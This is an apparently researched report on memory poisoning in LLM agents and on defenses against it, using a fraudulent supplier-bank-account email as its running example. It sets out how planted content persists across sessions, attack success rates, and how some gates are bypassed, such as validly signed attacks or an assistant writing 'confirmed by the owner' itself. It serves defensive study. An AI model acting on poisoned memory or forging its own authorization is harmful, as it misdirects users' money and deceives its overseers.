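A check in the payment tool can hold a transfer of 8,000 euros, but it won't catch one of 800 euros to the wrong account. If the office assistant saves the account number from the April email as a fact, small payments meant for the supplier will go to whoever controls that account. The company therefore needs some control over what enters the assistant's memory and a good enough record to undo a mistake.

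### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a catalog of attacks on AI systems, says attackers can do this through a conversation with the model or through outside text that the model reads. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its 2026 list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents (FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes a flaw Cisco researchers found in Claude Code that could turn a routine developer workflow into a persistent prompt injection.

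An ordinary injection can only do damage in the session where the agent reads it, but a stored one can do damage after the user has forgotten the email. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a detector watching one session can't observe both the injection and the later damage. In April there is no bad payment to detect, and in May the account number comes from the company's own memory. By then, the agent may have copied the number into summaries or into a store that other agents read.

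Delay doesn't seem to weaken a memory-poisoning attack. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) put up to eight other sessions between the poisoning and the task it was meant to affect, and attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51 to 61 percent of the time.

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare, because some count only the cases in which the agent retrieved the planted entry. Lin and colleagues give the example of InjecMEM, an attack that succeeded 77 percent of the time once the agent had retrieved the entry, but 36 percent overall.

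### One email on its way into memory

Here is how the April email might pass through a write path that the assistant doesn't control. The path is invented, but parts of it come from the proposals and experiments described below.

1. The assistant reads the email and proposes an entry with the new account number. The proposal goes into a queue, which the assistant can't use as memory.
2. Software attaches the email's ID and notes that it came from outside the company and that nobody has confirmed the sender.
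3. Software checks that the email really contains the number in the proposal.
4. A policy check finds that the entry would change a supplier's bank details. The company's policy requires the owner to confirm such changes by calling a phone number already on file.
5. The software quarantines the proposal and asks the owner to call. Until she answers, payments use the old account.
6. If the supplier confirms the change, the software commits the entry as a new version and links it to the old one. Otherwise, it rejects the proposal and leaves the memory as it was.

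The record might look like this while the proposal is in quarantine. Most of its fields come from a research system described in *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), and the fields for origin and permitted readers follow Lin and colleagues.

| Field | Content | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and relation | The supplier; bank account | Assistant |
| Proposed value | Account ending 4471 | Assistant |
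| Evidence | The sentence in the email that gives the number | Assistant |
| Source | Email 2210, received 10 April, 09:14 | Software |
| Origin | Outside the company, sender unconfirmed | Software |
| Written by | Office assistant, session 118 | Software |
| Permitted readers | Owner, office assistant | Software |
| Previous version | Version 3, account ending 0926 | Software |
| Status | Proposed, awaiting the owner's call | Software |

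The assistant must not be able to fill in a record's origin or status. Otherwise, an email could lead it to write "confirmed by the owner", and the claim would appear to have authority it lacks. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that write permission has to come from an actual check, not from a flag that the writer sets.

Quarantine requires the owner to make a phone call, and if the supplier really has changed banks, money may go to a closed account before that call. The company could hold payments to that supplier until the owner has called, but then a fake email would be enough to delay a real payment.

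### What a gate can check

A gate could screen proposed entries for text that looks like an attack. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a four-stage screen that caught 83 percent of prompt injections hidden in content and wrongly flagged only 1.5 percent of harmless texts full of suspicious words. But it refused none of 360 poisoned memories, which were plain false statements. The sentence "the supplier's account ends in 4471" looks the same whether it is true or false, so better screening of the wording wouldn't help much. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, also found that four defenses designed for prompt injection gave incomplete protection against memory poisoning.

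A language model can judge more than wording, but attackers can fool it too. *MemPoison* (2026) compares defenses by how often a poisoned memory pushes an agent toward the response the attacker wanted. When a model judged each write, the attack still succeeded in 18 percent of cases. Checking for consistency with existing memories did about as well overall, at 20 percent, but its failure rate rose from 5 percent at the first difficulty level to 28 percent at the third. Poison did more damage when it arrived through tools or other agents than when it was in the user's own messages, so a gate should probably be strictest with content from tools and other agents.

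#### Comparing the entry with its source

A gate can check whether the source supports a statement, instead of judging whether the statement is true. MemTxn does this without a model. The proposal must cite a passage that appears in the source, and every word of the proposed value must appear in that passage in the same order. If the check fails, the memory stays unchanged.

Cui and colleagues tested this rule on entries extracted from 12 conversation items they hadn't used in development. They made 179 altered entries from 60 supported ones by inserting a negation, changing the word order or substituting words from elsewhere.

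| Gate | Supported entries rejected (of 60) | Altered entries accepted (of 179) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of words match | 0 | 179 |
| At least 95% of words match | 0 | 64 |
| Judgment by a Qwen model | 3 | 72 |
| All words match, in order | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model accepted 72 of the altered entries, which is a reason to be cautious about letting models decide what enters memory. The researchers altered the entries in just the ways that the rule forbids, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

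The rule also allows a proposal to skip words, so it can miss a deleted "not", although it catches an added one. If the source contains "payments over 5,000 euros are not allowed without approval", the entry "payments over 5,000 euros are allowed without approval" would pass, since all its words appear in order. The rule can also reject an honest paraphrase, such as "one month" for "30 days". For an approval limit, copying the whole sentence would be safer.

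Even a perfect comparison with the source wouldn't stop the April email, because the email does say that the account has changed. Cui and colleagues state that their method establishes consistency with a source, not that the source is true.

#### Checking who wrote it

A gate can also require proof of who is writing. *SMSR* (2026) tests a gate that stores an entry only after software verifies its signature, a code that an approved writer computes with a secret key. Unsigned attacks never succeeded against this check, however convincing their wording, but they succeeded 87 to 100 percent of the time against a filter that looked for suspicious features of the text.

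Attacks that carried a valid signature got past the signature check and succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time. A second defense reduced the rate to 38 percent. In the supplier's case, a criminal who had broken into the supplier's real mailbox could send a false account number from the right address, and the email would pass any check on the sender.

#### Limiting what the entry can authorize

The assistant can remember a claim without believing or rejecting it. For example, it can remember that an email claimed a change of account without being allowed to pay that account. Louck's system, TMA-NM, enforces this by tying each entry's authority to its authenticated origin. A value from an untrusted origin can't determine a consequential action unless a trusted party endorses it.

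Louck tested TMA-NM with eight models and four attack methods that other researchers had published. The attacks succeeded 38 percent of the time against undefended agents and in none of 1,152 runs against TMA-NM. In one case, the attacker tried to have private data sent to an outside address. A model that judged the content let 44 percent of those attempts through, whereas TMA-NM blocked them all because the address came from an untrusted origin.

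The zero follows largely from the rule itself, since an attack of this kind cannot succeed if the software labels every origin correctly and refuses every unendorsed value. The effect on usefulness is more informative. Agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks both with and without the defense, so it didn't make them less useful in these tests. Usefulness fell when Louck removed the option to endorse entries, so owners need a practical way to endorse them. Endorsement is also a weak point, because the system will accept a false account number if the owner endorses it.

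#### Useful notes that a gate rejects

Some defenses leave untrusted entries in the store but rank them lower when the agent searches. Karunanidhi found that a ranking defense based on provenance may make no detectable difference. A stronger penalty could restore accuracy, but it could also exclude an untrusted entry whenever a trusted entry was moderately similar. That would be a serious loss for an office assistant, because most of what a company knows about its suppliers comes from outside. A correct email about a new delivery address might never appear in a search if an older trusted note covered the same subject.

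Karunanidhi suggests reserving some places in the search results for untrusted entries instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built this. The agent would see these entries with their origin attached, and a rule like Louck's could keep it from acting on them.

### Two proposals for governing the whole store

These checks cover separate parts of the problem. Two proposals from 2026 set out what a complete system should do. Lin and colleagues' survey, which first appeared in April and which they expanded in November, calls its proposal Verifiable Memory Governance, or VMG. It has five required capabilities:

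- **Write authorization:** every entry has an authenticated source and passes a permission check before the system stores it.
- **Provenance visibility:** an auditor can look up any entry and trace it through summaries and merges to the original write.
- **Principal-scoped retrieval:** a search returns only entries that the person or agent asking may currently read.
- **Rollbackability:** the system keeps recovery points and can restore memory from them without undoing later deletions or access restrictions.
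- **Verified forgetting:** after a deletion, the chance of recovering the content through a specified set of tests stays below a stated limit.

The survey gives each one a formal condition. Write authorization (WA) holds for the memory Mₜ at time t if

WA(Mₜ) := ∀m ∈ Mₜ, src(m) ≠ ⊥ ∧ auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

Here m is an entry, src(m) is its source, and ⊥ means that the source is missing. The function auth_W equals 1 if a check authenticates the source, ties it to this particular write and finds that the policy in force at the time of writing, t_w(m), allowed it. The condition for provenance visibility (PV) is

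PV(Mₜ) := ∀m ∈ Mₜ, Queryable(m) ∧ LineageComplete(m)

An entry is queryable if an authorized auditor can retrieve its provenance record. Its lineage is complete if the record identifies the original writes and every earlier version that the entry depends on.

Both conditions apply to every entry, so one untraceable note in a store of 10,000 makes the whole store fail. For practical tests, the survey proposes measuring the fraction of entries that an auditor can trace. A store can satisfy both conditions and still contain false entries, for example if the owner is authorized to change bank details and enters the wrong number.

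An empty store would satisfy both conditions, because it has no entries to violate them. Lin and colleagues therefore add a test of usefulness, which requires the agent to reach a minimum score on tasks that depend on memory. That minimum has to be higher than the agent's score with its memory switched off, so a gate that rejects everything would fail.

Lin and colleagues specify VMG in their survey but don't test it on a working system. They compare it with published descriptions of two memory services, Mem0 and MemOS. The Mem0 paper doesn't specify a procedure for authorizing writes or rolling them back. The MemOS description, which shares authors with the survey, includes provenance, snapshots and rollback. Lin and colleagues say these features still need testing, for example to see whether lineage stays complete when MemOS transforms an entry.

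The other proposal is the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework, or SSGM, from March 2026. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, base it on four principles:

1. A gate compares each proposed entry with a set of protected core facts and rejects it if they contradict each other.
2. A filter on retrieval requires cryptographic proof that an entry came from a trusted source, and excludes entries that have gone too long without use.
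3. Retrieval respects access rights as well as similarity to the query.
4. The system keeps an append-only log of raw events beside the editable memory and periodically corrects the memory against the log.

The gate adds a proposed update ΔM to memory unless ΔM and the core facts together imply a contradiction. If the supplier's old account number is a core fact, the gate will reject the email's claim. It will also reject a genuine change of account, a problem Lam and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a user who moves house. If the old number isn't a core fact, the gate won't block the email's claim. The formula also only adds entries to memory, so replacing an old number with a new one would require another operation.

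The raw log is meant to limit the gradual damage from rewriting. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total could reach 400ε after 400 rewrites. If the system corrects the memory against the log every 20 rewrites, the error can grow by only about 20ε between corrections, plus whatever error each correction leaves behind. Lam and colleagues prove a general version of this, but their proof assumes that the correction works. In practice, a model might have to reread a long log and decide which notes no longer match it, and it could make mistakes in doing so. The log would also preserve the false email word for word, so a note could match the log and still have the wrong account number.

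SSGM is entirely conceptual. Lam and colleagues offer three hypotheses for others to test, including that the gate will slow writes to memory. They suggest a system could accept updates immediately and check them in the background. This would suit a note about a client's preferred greeting better than one about their bank account, which the assistant might use before the check has finished.

Other researchers have tested some of the parts, including signatures, limits on untrusted values, checks against a source and rollback to earlier states. Lin and colleagues identify a gap in evaluating how prevention, containment and recovery work together.

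### Lineage through summaries

A label on the original entry is of little use if the next summary drops it. For example, at the end of April the assistant might write "Supplier records updated, printer's account now ends in 4471". If the software records only that the assistant wrote this note, a stranger's claim about the account will look like the company's own statement.

Louck studies two other ways a claim can gain unwarranted authority. A trusted tool may repeat it, so that it seems to come from the tool, or several entries may repeat it and look like independent confirmation. An agent's notes can also state a claim more confidently than the user did, as sometimes happened in PASB, a benchmark described by Lin and colleagues. Editing those notes made the agents rely less on the claims.

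To preserve lineage, software has to attach to each summary the IDs and versions of the entries it was made from. Zhu and Wu give every item a pointer to its evidence. The pointer may lead through other summaries but has to end at the raw material. An auditor could then trace the April summary to the entry, the entry to email 2210, and the email to the sentence with the account number.

It is hard to know which sources shaped a summary. The cautious method is to list everything the model could read while writing it, but then a summary of 40 emails lists all 40 as sources, and one untrusted email could make the whole summary untrusted. The alternative is to estimate which sources influenced the text and keep only the stronger links, but this could miss the link that matters. MemLineage, a system that Lin and colleagues discuss, can only guarantee that labels carry over if the essential links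 stay above its influence threshold. An operator can reduce the problem by having the model summarize outside email separately from the owner's instructions.

Lineage also matters when removing bad entries. In a study that Lin and colleagues cite, an agent learned new skills from earlier ones, and some of the earlier ones were harmful. Removing only the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all. Without lineage, an operator who deletes the false account entry may leave the April summary in place, and the assistant could later copy the number back from that summary.

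Many memory services don't keep this information, according to Zhu and Wu's comparison of their own system with its competitors. They say Mem0 loses provenance when it updates an entry, and Memobase deletes the raw messages after processing them. Supermemory uses a model to link corrections to the entries they correct. Zhu and Wu warn that a wrong link would silently corrupt the chain of versions.

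Recording lineage doesn't by itself prevent an attack. In Louck's test with the outside address, 78.5 percent of attacks succeeded against a defense based on lineage, the same as with no defense. The defense checked for conflicts with known values, and the attacker's address didn't conflict with any.

### Undoing a bad write

Suppose the owner approves the change on 12 April after calling the phone number in the email instead of the one on file. On 22 April, the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. The company now has to undo a write that passed every check.

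In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built an undo function for this kind of situation. Their system saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write, along with a short description of what changed. The owner could ask it to "go back to before the printer's account changed". It would then search the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, have another model rerank the results, and restore the top-ranked snapshot.

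To test it, the researchers had agents read complete conversations, return to an earlier point, and answer questions about that point. The table gives the results on LoCoMo as F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to roll back, but leave memory unchanged | 2% | 3% | 1% |
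| Do the same with the full history in the prompt | 19% | 21% | 14% |
| Retrieve relevant passages | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| Restore a snapshot | 36% | 39% | 31% |

Restoring a snapshot worked best with all three models, because it removed the later information and the agent didn't have to ignore it. These are small models, though, and stronger ones might be better at ignoring it when told to.

Finding the right snapshot was much less reliable. ChronoMem ranked the correct snapshot first for only 21 percent of requests on LoCoMo and 33 percent on MemoryAgentBench, a test with frequent updates. It ranked the correct one in the top five for 39 and 60 percent, respectively. A wrong choice could be damaging because restoring a snapshot discards all the later ones. An operator should have the system show the snapshot's date and the changes it would remove, and wait for the owner's approval before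 restoring it.

MemTxn addresses the narrower problem of memory updates interrupted by a fault. One update may change several linked records, such as the new version, the pointer to the current version and the event log, so a fault partway through can leave some changed and others unchanged. Before each update, MemTxn saves a map of which version of every entry is active. After a fault, it restores that map without having to work out which records the fault affected.

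Cui and colleagues introduced four kinds of fault into 68 conversation histories. In the hardest setting, where 16 of 64 active entries were affected, MemTxn restored the correct state in all 272 runs. A simpler method that undid only one entry failed in all 136 runs where the fault had left an update half finished or the event log out of sync. The tests didn't cover simultaneous updates, repeated faults or damage to the saved map. MemTxn also relies on something else to detect faults, and a false account number stored correctly isn't a fault of this kind.

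Restoring the whole store to its state on 11 April would remove the false number, but also every good note the assistant had made since then. If the store recorded lineage, the operator could withdraw only the false entry and whatever came from it. Lin and colleagues describe a repair method that traces how memories led to actions, keeps anything with independent support and redoes only the affected steps. The method improved recovery and reduced costs, but some errors later came back.

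A rollback can also restore something that should stay deleted. If the company removes the former client's details on 2 June and restores a May snapshot in July, his details could return with it. VMG's condition for rollback rules this out:

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(M at t₀))

L is the part of memory the agent can use, t₀ is the recovery point, and Pₜ applies the deletions and access rules in force now. The restored memory has to match the old memory with those rules applied, so the client's details stay out.

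None of these systems can recover money the assistant has already sent, and Su and colleagues exclude such outside effects from ChronoMem's scope. But the company can record which version of the account number each payment used. It could then list every payment made to the false account between 12 and 22 April and ask the bank to recall them, though this may not work. A change of bank details is therefore worth holding until someone has called the right phone number. A note about how a client likes invoices laid out can go straight into memory because it is easy to undo.

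## Resolving contradictions between memories

The company has paid a supplier at an account ending in 0926 for two years. In April, a second account number, ending in 4471, appears in the office assistant's memory. A write gate can delay an entry like this, but every store will eventually hold conflicting entries, and some of the conflicts will be legitimate. The way to handle a conflict depends on how it arose.

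### Four ways to end up with two account numbers

| What happened | What the memory should say afterwards |
|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 4471 is current, and 0926 is the old account |
| The assistant misread an invoice, or the email was false | 0926 is current, and 4471 was a mistake |
| The owner's spreadsheet and the supplier's website disagree, and nobody has checked | Both numbers, with their sources, and a note that the question is open |
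| The supplier takes euros in one account and dollars in the other | Both numbers, each with its currency |

The two entries could look exactly the same in all four cases, so the curator needs to know something about where they came from.

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested how well six memory systems handle three of these situations. They wrote four years of conversations for each of 12 simulated users, averaging about 204,000 tokens per user. Some contained real updates, such as a new home, others contained false contradictions of facts that can't change, such as a birthplace, and others contained preferences that depend on circumstances, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

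| System | Real updates | False contradictions | Conditional preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 55% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 49% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 36% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 36% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 28% |

No system did best on every kind of contradiction. LangMem was the best at handling updates but the worst at conditional preferences. False contradictions were the hardest kind on average. When asked whether the history contained a contradiction at all, the best system recognized only 25 percent of them. Memobase recognized 7 percent but correctly answered 42 percent of the questions about them, so a correct answer doesn't mean that a system detected the contradiction.

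In the test's false contradictions, the true value always came first, so a system that never changed a birthplace would have got every one of those questions right. That rule would be less reliable in practice, because the first entry in a real store might be the misheard one. Software can still keep a list of fields that shouldn't change and prompt someone to confirm any new value for them.

### Conflicts that nobody points out

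A system can't resolve a conflict until it detects that two entries concern the same thing. This is hard because people and models describe the same fact in many ways. In *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), a model filed facts about 239 distinct subjects and attributes under 346 labels. If "5K PB" and "personal best over 5 km" are separate entries, updating one leaves the old time in the other.

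Cui and colleagues treat two entries as about the same fact if their labels share at least 60 percent of their words. They count a conflict only if the values differ enough and come from different sources, so a single email that gave two account numbers wouldn't trigger the check. Qin and Lu use embeddings to shortlist similar labels, then ask a model whether they mean the same thing.

Neither method would catch a conflict between entries about different subjects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls these implicit conflicts. In one of its examples, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions breaking a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should take the injury into account.

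The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user mentions living in Seattle, then setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines another, as the broken leg does. For each scenario, Chao and colleagues asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked a question based on the false assumption that it did, and set a task that depended on the new situation. The table averages the two kinds of scenario.

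| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Task depends on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 20% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| LightMem | 37% | 1% | 16% | 18% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 1% | 14% | 8% |
| Zep | 7% | 1% | 11% | 6% |
| CUPMem | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 55.2 percent, the highest of the nine models tested without a memory system. It usually identified a fact as outdated when asked directly, but it used the old fact when the question assumed it was still true. An office assistant would normally get requests of the second kind, such as "pay the printer the usual way", which assumes that the printer's account number is still valid.

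Four of the five existing memory systems scored below 10 percent. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 9 percent when given the conversation directly, so the weak model explains much of this. But LightMem's way of updating memory also seems to have contributed. For the first two kinds of question, its search found the new information 78 percent of the time. When that information first arrived, LightMem had retrieved the outdated entry in 61 percent of cases but updated only 3 percent of the entries it retrieved. Both versions then stayed in the store, and the old one usually ranked first when a question mentioned the old fact.

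CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. When a new message arrives, a model looks for memory entries the message might affect, including entries on related subjects. It then decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value unknown. The model that later answers questions can treat only the active entries as current. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, above Gemini's. It helped least with tasks that depended on the new fact, where Gemini did much better.

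The gain is large enough to take seriously, but it should also be tested on ordinary conversations. Every scenario in the benchmark contains a conflict, so a system isn't penalized for marking entries outdated too readily. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has grown used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, after dry heat drove it indoors. The benchmark treats living in Portland as outdated, but the user could be on vacation, so an assistant would do better to ask than to change their home address.

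### At writing, in the background or at reading

CUPMem settles conflicts when new information arrives, as Mem0's original design did. The order of events is obvious at that point, and the system resolves each conflict once instead of every time someone asks.

A background job can resolve contradictions after the system has stored new memories. Vectorize's *resolving memory conflicts* (2026) describes one that searches for existing entries a new fact might contradict, limits how much text it compares, and keeps a history of how the facts changed. Anthropic's dreaming is also a background job. The agent doesn't have to wait, but until the job runs, the store contains both versions of a changed fact, such as the owner's old and new approval limits.

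The third possibility is to store everything and have the model resolve contradictions when it answers. The model can then take the question into account, which helps when the right answer depends on circumstances. However, it has to resolve the same contradiction again for each question, and it may not always reach the same answer.

Outdated entries can also mislead a model that is shown the current one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) tested two small models on 74 questions. For each question, the models received four numbered statements and were told that higher numbers were newer. Both models answered every question correctly when one statement contained the answer and the other three were unrelated. When an outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. In every error,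 the model gave the outdated answer.

That test was unusually hard in that the outdated statements often matched general knowledge, while the newer ones were invented, such as that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. A model has no general knowledge of a supplier's bank account that would conflict with an update. The newer and larger of the two models also did much better, so a current frontier model might rarely make this mistake.

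Qin and Lu tested how a small model, Qwen3-4B, handles repeated changes. They told it about objects that moved up to eight times, then asked where one of them was. In their own system, software updated the object's location with each message. They compared this with searching the original messages when the question was asked.

| Times the object moved | Updated at writing | Searched at reading | Searched, with messages numbered in order |
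|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 73% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 43% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 25% | 64% |

The search nearly always found the right messages, but it ranked them by similarity, and the model couldn't work out the order in which they had arrived. When the model received the relevant chain of messages in that order, it scored at least 94 percent. So a system that waits until reading to resolve contradictions can do well if software first selects the relevant entries and sorts them by arrival.

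In ordinary conversations, however, Qin and Lu's store of current values did worse than searching the original messages. On 78 questions about facts that had changed, the store gave 53 percent correct answers, compared with 69 percent for the search. People often mention a change in passing, as in "beat my PB of 25:50", and the small model failed to record it. A larger model recorded more but scored only 62 percent. A system that resolves conflicts when it saves memories therefore still needs the original messages as a fallback.

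Their best compromise was to search the messages but leave out any that a later one had replaced. This cut the share of outdated answers from 24 to 11 percent and lowered accuracy slightly, to 65 percent. But when the method was applied to all 500 questions in the benchmark, accuracy on those that needed counting or combining fell from 29 to 15 percent. A question such as "how many films have I watched?" needs every film the user mentioned, but the software treated each new film as replacing the last. New information often adds to old information without contradicting it, so a system that is too quick to replace old messages will lose part of the answer.

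### What each rule does with the supplier

Once a system has found a conflict, it needs some rule for choosing. The simplest is last write wins, in which the newest entry replaces the older one. Cui and colleagues write it as

Resolve(C) = the entry q in C with the highest ν(q)

where C is the set of conflicting entries and ν(q) is the position of entry q in time order. They say plainly that this applies a rule about chronology and "does not establish semantic truth".

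Some systems weaken the old entry instead of replacing it. In *FadeMem* (2026), when a model judges that two entries contradict each other, the software multiplies the older entry's strength by exp(−ρa). The variable a is the age gap between the entries as a fraction of a set number of days, capped at 1, and ρ controls how strong the effect is. The older an entry is relative to the one that contradicts it, the more strength it loses. This is backwards for bank account numbers, because a number that has worked for two years deserves more trust than one the company recorded last week.

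Zep uses dated validity: when a new fact replaces an old one, it marks the old fact as no longer valid but keeps it. This works better than overwriting when documents arrive out of order. Suppose the assistant files a three-year-old invoice that shows an even earlier account. A last-write-wins rule based on arrival time would make that outdated account the current one. Zep can date the fact from the invoice and keep 0926 as the current account, if the model extracting the fact reads the date correctly.

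Add-only storage keeps conflicting facts instead of resolving them when they are written. MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, an outside account of several products, says that a later version of Mem0 works this way. It reports that having a model resolve conflicts at every write was slower and less accurate than adding everything and improving the search. The newer version removes only exact duplicates and works out dates as it extracts facts. It relies on ranking to put the current fact first, so if the ranking is poor, the search returns the old fact.

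Source priority ranks entries by who or what they came from. Nakrani argues in an online guide that the order should be fixed in code and applied before the model answers. The system then flags the losing entry for checking instead of discarding it. Each field needs its own order, because the best source on delivery dates is the supplier, while the best source on the owner's approval limit is the owner herself.

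The table shows which account the assistant would pay under each rule after the April email. In the last column, the supplier has opened account 4471 for dollar payments only, and the assistant has a euro invoice to pay.

| Rule | The supplier really changed banks | The email is false | 4471 is only for dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last write wins | 4471, correct | 4471, wrong | 4471, wrong |
| Dated validity | 4471, correct | 4471, wrong, but 0926 is still on record | 4471, wrong |
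| Add-only | Whichever the search and the model favor | Whichever they favor | Whichever they favor, perhaps helped by the word "dollars" |
| Source priority | 0926 until someone confirms the change | 0926, correct | 0926, correct, but wrong for the next dollar invoice |

No rule gets all three right. Recency is right only if the change is real, and the date doesn't show whether the email was authentic. A mistake under source priority is safer, because a payment to a closed account usually comes back, while a payment to a criminal usually doesn't.

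Combining the rules works better than using either alone. The company could use the newest entry from the most trusted source and treat anything from a less trusted source as an unconfirmed claim. Then 4471 would take effect as soon as the owner confirmed it, and a later email couldn't replace it. *LatticeMind* (2026), a system for several agents that share a memory, does something similar for claims about the state of software. It compares how well supported and how recent the claims are, and uses a model only to break ties. It keeps the losing claim and labels it as contested or superseded.

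### Leaving a conflict open

A curator doesn't have to pick a winner immediately. In Qin and Lu's system, a model chooses one of several operations whenever new information arrives about a known fact:

- Accept makes the new value current and marks the old one as superseded.
- Reject also makes the new value current, but records that the old one was wrong.
- Contest keeps the old value for now, flags it as disputed and records the new one as an alternative.
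- Resolve ends a dispute by making one alternative current and marking the others as wrong.
- Revoke withdraws the current value and brings back the one before it.

If the new information simply agrees with the current value, the system adds it as supporting evidence.

The researchers tested contest and resolve on 140 disputes. In each, two reports gave different locations for the same object, with nothing to suggest which was newer or more reliable. Eight unrelated messages followed, and then a check established where the object was. Afterward, the model answered 97.9 percent of questions correctly from the researchers' store, 57.1 percent from a store of the raw messages, and 39.3 percent from Graphiti, the open-source graph software behind Zep.

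With the raw store, the model noticed the disagreement 96.4 percent of the time before the check. But after the check, the store held both reports and the check as separate messages, so the model had to work out again for every question which one settled the matter. Graphiti usually chose between the reports too early, as they arrived, and left both valid in only 10.7 percent of its graphs.

These figures may exaggerate the advantage. Qwen3-4B also built the Graphiti graphs, and in another of the paper's tests, a larger model raised Graphiti's accuracy from 15 to 77 percent. The disputes were also clearly worded. Qin and Lu say that nearly all updates in their more natural data were simple replacements, so the test doesn't show how often a model would recognize a real dispute in a company's mail.

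Keeping the old value makes it possible to undo a mistaken update. Suppose a client's budget is 30,000 dollars, a message raises it to 50,000, and a week later someone says the 50,000 was an error. A system that has deleted the first figure can't return to it unless the user states it again, and they may not remember it. In tests of this kind, one system recovered the earlier value every time when it had kept replaced values and never when it had deleted them. Graphiti kept the old values but also recovered none, because it has no operation for restoring them.

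For the supplier, contesting is the right operation. The assistant keeps 0926, flags it as disputed and tells the owner. It can also explain why it hasn't paid, which it couldn't do if the email had silently replaced the old number or a gate had silently rejected the email.

### How well fixed rules work

Software can apply last write wins (keeping the newest value) without a model, and there is a good argument that it should, because published systems do badly on FactConsolidation, a test in the MemoryAgentBench benchmark. Systems receive a numbered list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, are told that higher numbers are newer, and must answer questions with the latest value. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) reports scores of 18 percent for Mem0 and 7 percent for Zep on questions about a single fact. On questions that link several facts, none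 of 22 systems scored above 7 percent.

Reddy and Challaram propose having a model find the relevant statements and ordinary code pick the newest. In a revised version of the paper, *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, they argue that a model can fail even with the right evidence because it has to filter that evidence, resolve conflicts, ignore its own prior beliefs and write an answer all at once. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that the comparison changed the prompt, format and temperature setting along with the method, so it doesn't show how much the code alone contributed.

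An audit of the benchmark gives clearer evidence. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that uses 35 sentence patterns and no language model. It keeps the latest value of each fact and looks up the answer. They developed it on one of the benchmark's four lists and ran it unchanged on the others. It correctly answered 80.25 percent of the 800 questions, including 94 percent of those about a single fact. Prompting GPT-4.1-mini to always prefer the later statement raised its accuracy on single-fact questions only from 36 to 40 percent.

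The audit also found 67 questions where the official answer depends on a statement that a later one replaced. One question requires the capital of India. The list gives New Delhi and later Grosseto, so under the benchmark's rule the answer should be Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 85 percent of the questions that the program solved and 10 percent of these 67. A system that follows the instructions perfectly therefore can't get full marks, and these errors explain part of the low scores on linked facts.

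So a low score here mostly means that a system is bad at tracking which statement is newest. That is a real weakness, but it is easy to fix with code. However, the program succeeds because the benchmark numbers every statement and guarantees that the newest one is true, and neither condition holds for company email.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* shows how much harder resolving contradictions is without the numbers. Its 530 invented questions involve dates in ordinary language, facts that expire, and facts that change and later change back. A system labels each entry as current or outdated, then removes the outdated ones before a model answers. The table shows the gain in percentage points over giving the model every entry without labels.

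| How the system labeled the entries | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fixed rules, with the model deciding unclear cases | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Correct labels supplied by the researcher | 17 | 20 | 24 |

The fixed rules labeled 81 percent of entries correctly but barely helped. Their main mistake was with facts that returned to an earlier value. If a supplier moved to a new bank and then returned to the old one, the software would treat the last message as a duplicate of the first and keep the new bank as current. Letting a model decide such cases helped considerably, but only with the two Claude models.

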